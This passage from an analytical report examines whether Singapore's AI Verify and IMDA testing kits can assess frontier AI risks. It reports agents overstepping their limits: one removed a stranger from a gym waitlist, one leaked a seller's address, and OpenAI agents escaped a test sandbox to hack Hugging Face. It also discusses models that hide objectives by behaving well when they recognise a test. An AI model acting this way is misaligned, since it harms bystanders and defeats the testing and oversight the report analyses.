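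In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Preparing to Monitor the Impacts* (2026), a speech at another event the same day, Teo said that trust in AI agents would require testing, eventually standards, and outside firms to vouch for the results. She distinguished between a company claiming that its system is safe and someone else attesting to it, which is close to what AI Verify's critics say. However, the incentive she offered companies was commercial. She urged them to treat safety as an advantage over competitors rather than something to comply with reluctantly.

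In September, Teo said that AI "may eventually need" a safety regime like that of civil aviation, according to Lee (2026) in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Her LinkedIn post, which AsiaOne quoted, was firmer about the need: "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI." But a "set-up" could be a law, a licensing system or a collection of voluntary standards. Teo gave no date and announced no bill, and she said that AI safeguards still needed more research and testing. As examples of what Singapore was already doing, she listed AI Verify, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the governance frameworks.

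The comparison with aviation supports the critics' case more than AI Verify's. Teo attributed passengers' confidence to hundreds or even thousands of "standards and regulations", and airlines cannot opt out of safety inspections. If AI needs the same kind of trust, a wholly voluntary scheme seems unlikely to provide it in the long run, at least for uses where a failure could badly hurt someone.

The government's statements since then have been similarly open-ended. On 6 October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that Teo was considering tighter protection as AI systems grow more autonomous. The next day Tan Kiat How, who ran IMDA before Lew and is now a senior minister of state, said that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for AI agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to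 implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). Stronger safeguards for high-risk uses could well include compulsory tests, but the government has not yet promised any.

Parliament returned to the subject on 4 November, when the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry where anyone dealing with an AI agent could check its identity and permissions. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, supported the proposal's aims but said the government would work with industry, build on emerging standards and assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed.

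Some narrower versions are under way. MAS is working with banks and AI firms on a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before it carries out a transaction, and keep records that auditors can check. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is developing an internal register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and other companies whether the internet's domain name system could help identify agents.

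These projects would identify the person responsible after an agent does something wrong, which testing doesn't do. Lau told parliament that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us". Still, a company could register an agent and name a responsible manager without having tested the agent.

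## Can this kind of testing assess the risks of the most advanced AI?

IMDA built AI Verify to check systems such as loan and hiring models. A company can complete every check without learning whether the model behind its product could help someone carry out a cyberattack or could escape its developer's control. Severe dangers like these from the most capable models are known as frontier risks. Critics give three reasons to doubt that Singapore's approach can deal with them. The standard tests omit most of these risks, the companies that run the tests have little power over models built abroad, and a model can pass a test without being safe.

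### What the standard tests leave out

*Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, a discussion draft published by the AI Verify Foundation in October 2023, sorts the available tests of large language models and recommends a minimum set to run before release, whatever the model is for. The set covers bias, factual accuracy, toxic output, robustness and data governance, which here means checking whether a model repeats its training data or leaks private information. It deliberately leaves out tests for "extreme risks", which the catalogue puts in a separate category and reserves for frontier models.

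Few such tests existed. The compilers found ways to test whether a model can attack computer systems, help to acquire weapons, manipulate people, copy itself beyond its developer's control or recognise that someone is testing it. They found none for deception, long-term planning, scientific knowledge with harmful uses or any of the "alignment risks" on their list, which include seeking power and resisting shutdown. They accepted that they might have missed some work, but described the gap between frontier models and the tools for checking them as a concerning trend. Lew had said much the same about AI testing in general three months earlier.

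The May 2025 update, which extended AI Verify to generative AI, did not fill this gap. The AI Verify Foundation now lists 106 process checks, including 17 for safety and 14 for security. But IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes the framework as a "process checklist". One item on the checklist recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms, but the company has to find those tests elsewhere.

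The Starter Kit supplies many of them. The final version, released in January 2026, adds biased decisions to the four risks in the 2025 draft. It concentrates on applications because these affect the public most directly. As with AI Verify, each organisation sets its own pass mark. When an application does badly, IMDA advises testing its components. These are mostly parts built around the model, such as filters, instructions and retrieved documents, and testing them is very different from examining the computations inside the model.

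For most companies this is a sensible place to stop. The furniture shop from earlier has neither the staff nor any reason to find out whether the model behind its chatbot could help design a weapon. But somebody has to find out, and a company that follows the Starter Kit exactly will not have done so.

### Testing what an agent does

AI agents make it harder to leave serious risks to specialists, because ordinary companies now deploy systems that can take harmful actions. In January 2026, IMDA launched its first response, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, the framework explains the risks of agents and how to deploy them responsibly, and emphasises that humans remain accountable. IMDA added case studies from real organisations in May.

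The framework did not tell companies how to test an agent. IMDA's Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability followed on 14 October 2026. Chee reports that Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, launched it with recent examples of agents going wrong. One agent, asked to book a gym class in Australia, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. Another, made by Meta, gave a buyer on Facebook Marketplace the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

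The guide has four steps, according to AsiaOne: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. In the Marketplace case, a developer following these steps would first list what could go wrong, including the disclosure of an address. It would then set up a practice sale in which a simulated buyer asks where to collect the item. Next, it would check the agent's log to see what information the agent opened, what it sent, whether it had permission and whether any safeguard stopped it. Once the agent was live, the developer would keep monitoring it and repeat the tests, for example after switching to a new model.

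The third step matters because the final output can look fine. In the Marketplace case, the agent found a buyer and arranged the collection, which is what a seller normally wants. Only a record of its actions would show that it had given away the address.

A joint test by the Singapore and South Korean AI safety institutes supports this approach. It examined whether agents could complete 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service and office work, without leaking data. The summary published with Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents could complete a task and still mishandle the data, so a correct result was not enough to judge safety.

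The guide is IMDA's best answer to the complaint about coverage. It deals with unauthorised actions, which a test of a chatbot's answers could easily miss. While writing it, IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents. But the guide is meant for organisations checking their own agents before and during use, and they would not learn from it what the same model could do for a criminal who had removed the safeguards.

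### Risks from outside Singapore

Lim How Khang, who defends Singapore's approach, concedes that some risks lie largely beyond it. Most harm from AI arises when a bank, clinic or employer uses a system, and the regulator for that sector can see it happen. But when a model that many companies share fails, or someone abroad launches an AI-assisted cyberattack, there may be no Singapore company deploying the system and no obvious regulator to respond. Lim calls these the hardest risks for an approach centred on deployers to address, and expects cyber and security agencies or future laws to deal with them.

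Making AI Verify compulsory would do little against foreign attackers, who are unlikely to comply. Lim also points out that a small country's laws alone cannot change how frontier models are built. This is a fair defence of Singapore's decision not to regulate model developers on its own, but that decision leaves the country dependent on tests by other governments or the developers.

Manoj Harjani raised a related problem in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in summer 2025. He thinks debates about AI governance, not only Singapore's, dwell on unintended harms such as bias and pay too little attention to people who deliberately misuse or manipulate AI. One of his examples is an attack that fools the face recognition system controlling entry to a building. He says such attacks are hard to detect and that companies become more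 exposed to them as they adopt more AI.

IMDA has since addressed part of this. The January 2026 Starter Kit includes tests for prompts designed to override an application's safeguards, including attacks that reach the application indirectly. These tests are for applications built on language models, so they would not help the owner of the face recognition system. They also cover attacks on AI, whereas in Lim's example the attacker uses AI against someone else.

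Harjani also observed that Singapore had "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and preferred to deal with what it could address at the time. He was unsure that this would be enough. Singapore's leaders have since become more willing to talk about global control of AI. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had called for an independent international body to govern AI. This is more ambitious than testing applications, but it leaves open what IMDA should do if the body is never created.

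IMDA's most direct response to cyberattacks is the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, announced on the same day as the guide to testing agents. More than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI will study how to respond to faster attacks, strengthen critical systems and share intelligence about new techniques. AsiaOne reports that the taskforce is expected to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027.

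Strengthening cyber defences suits the problem better than another test would, because a telecoms company can repair its weak points without knowing which model an attacker will use or who built it. But the taskforce covers only the infocomm and media sector, and it has not yet published its advice. Better defences would also do little about Lim's other example, a fault in a model that many Singapore companies already rely on.

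### Does Singapore test frontier models before release?

Finding such a fault early would require examining the model itself, preferably before its developer releases it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is the obvious body to keep the government's 2023 promise to test frontier models. According to its *About Us* page, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University is the designated institute. The centre drives the technical work with IMDA, which handles policy and international work. IMDA is also one of the centre's two funders, under a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022, during Lew's tenure.

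The institute does test models and publish results, concentrating on how well safeguards hold up in different languages and cultures and on how agents behave. Testing across languages and cultures is valuable because most safety tests are in English. For one joint exercise with other countries' institutes, Singapore brought together experts to test models in 10 languages, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit* notes, and outsiders could already use both. Another exercise, described in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

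Much of this work is about getting the measurements right, which is difficult even for simple tests. In a pilot exercise reported by NIST, the Singapore, British and American institutes tested a model on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The institutes shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers differently. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. If different settings can change a mathematics score by six points, a regulator should be wary of a single figure for something as hard to define as the ability to deceive.

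The Singapore institute's account of its own work does not mention testing models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave the British institute an early version of a model in September 2025, and that the institute examined the model for signs of self-preservation and awareness of being tested. Singapore does not appear to have had comparable access.

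IMDA wants to be able to test the most advanced models for risk. On 12 June 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft to develop ways of testing models, including across languages, and to exchange information on good practice. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reports that Singapore also hoped to explore ways of getting access to frontier models. This followed Anthropic's decision to share Claude Mythos Preview only with selected firms because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. IMDA argued that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences.

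IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft was not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but pointed out that it has its own model and offers many others through its cloud service. Access to models that customers can already use helps in developing tests, but it doesn't let Singapore find a dangerous capability before the public gets the model.

An agreement with Anthropic on 14 October gave Singapore more direct contact with a developer of advanced AI. Anthropic promised technical exchanges with MDDI, IMDA's parent ministry, to evaluate its models for safety and security. But Koh reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is also a major investor in Anthropic. That need not influence a test, but it is a good reason for the government to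 publish its testers' findings, including any that embarrass the company.

On this evidence, Singapore publishes useful research on testing but has not shown that it routinely examines frontier models before release. Other developers may give it access on terms that are not public, but the Microsoft and Anthropic agreements look more like early steps towards pre-release testing than proof that it is happening.

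An institute with early access to frontier agents would also have to keep them contained while choosing the right tests. AI Verify's designers did not have to consider this danger, because a loan model does no damage while a company tests it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to complete a task they had been given. OpenAI had not intended the attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their agents had hacked other organisations too, according to Chee.

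### What a passed test can prove

Even an institute with early access and a secure laboratory would face a more basic difficulty. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that watching what a model does cannot establish that it lacks a hidden objective. The two researchers, from Lexsi Labs, think observed behaviour is often good enough when testing for bias or robustness.

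They argue that seeing a model write malicious code once is enough to show that it can, but showing that a model has no hidden objective requires ruling out something that may not appear in its answers. If one model has no such objective and another has one but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both give the same answers, and the tester can't use the test record to tell which is which. Adding more tests doesn't help if the second model recognises those as well. Cleverer tests may expose it, but if they don't, the tester still can't distinguish the two models.

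Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if models can conceal their objectives during testing. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that the other 900 always pass. If the test catches 80 of the 100, 920 models pass and 20 of those have the objective, so a pass cuts the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to about 2%. If all 100 recognise the test and behave, every model passes and the chance is still 10%. A tester looking at a pass doesn't usually know which of these situations applies.

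The example also shows the argument's limits. A test that catches some deceptive models is worth running, and passing it is some evidence that a model is not deceptive. A pass provides no evidence only when concealment is perfect. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models.

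Seth and Sankarapu favour examining a model's internal workings instead. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to recognise a particular state, such as an intention to deceive. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers needed access to the model's internal workings, which independent testers seldom have. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that these techniques are too immature to be conclusive on their own, and that a developer might train a model so that its probe results look good. They therefore propose a voluntary trial in which outside testers would try to reproduce several kinds of internal evidence and publish the result even if they failed.

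They discuss Singapore directly and mostly favourably. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, asking whether an independent tester could check the claims each one calls for. They gave only Singapore's a partly green rating, because testers can routinely check what AI Verify measures, such as bias and robustness. The rest of its rating was amber because AI Verify does not deal with hidden objectives or deception. They acknowledge that the ratings rest partly on judgement, but AI Verify was one of the four entries they checked against the original text.

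Their paper is therefore more a warning against using AI Verify beyond its intended scope than a criticism of its design. A bank can reasonably use the toolkit to measure whether a loan model treats two groups differently, but the bank or its customers would be mistaken to read the toolkit's report as evidence that a frontier model has no hidden aims.

Supporters of behavioural testing reply that it is enough for aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what these products can do. Nobody can yet describe the limits of a frontier model in the same way. Josephine Teo's comparison with aviation is therefore a better guide to how much oversight AI may need than to whether today's tests could provide it.

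IMDA's guide to testing agents only partly meets this objection. A log of an agent's actions shows far more than its final answer does, so the agent has to hide more to escape notice. But an agent that recognised the test could still leave a log that shows nothing wrong. The guide's advice to keep monitoring is more useful here, because the organisation might catch an agent that behaves well in a test but differently once it is live, though possibly after it has done some harm.

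The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the reply that best fits the problem. In 2025 more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore and agreed on which technical questions in AI safety most need research. The 2026 edition also covers the growth in misuse and incidents, and has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026). An agreed research agenda can direct money and people towards developing tests that don't yet exist. Until researchers produce those tests, neither IMDA nor an accredited tester can reliably certify that a frontier model isn't hiding something.
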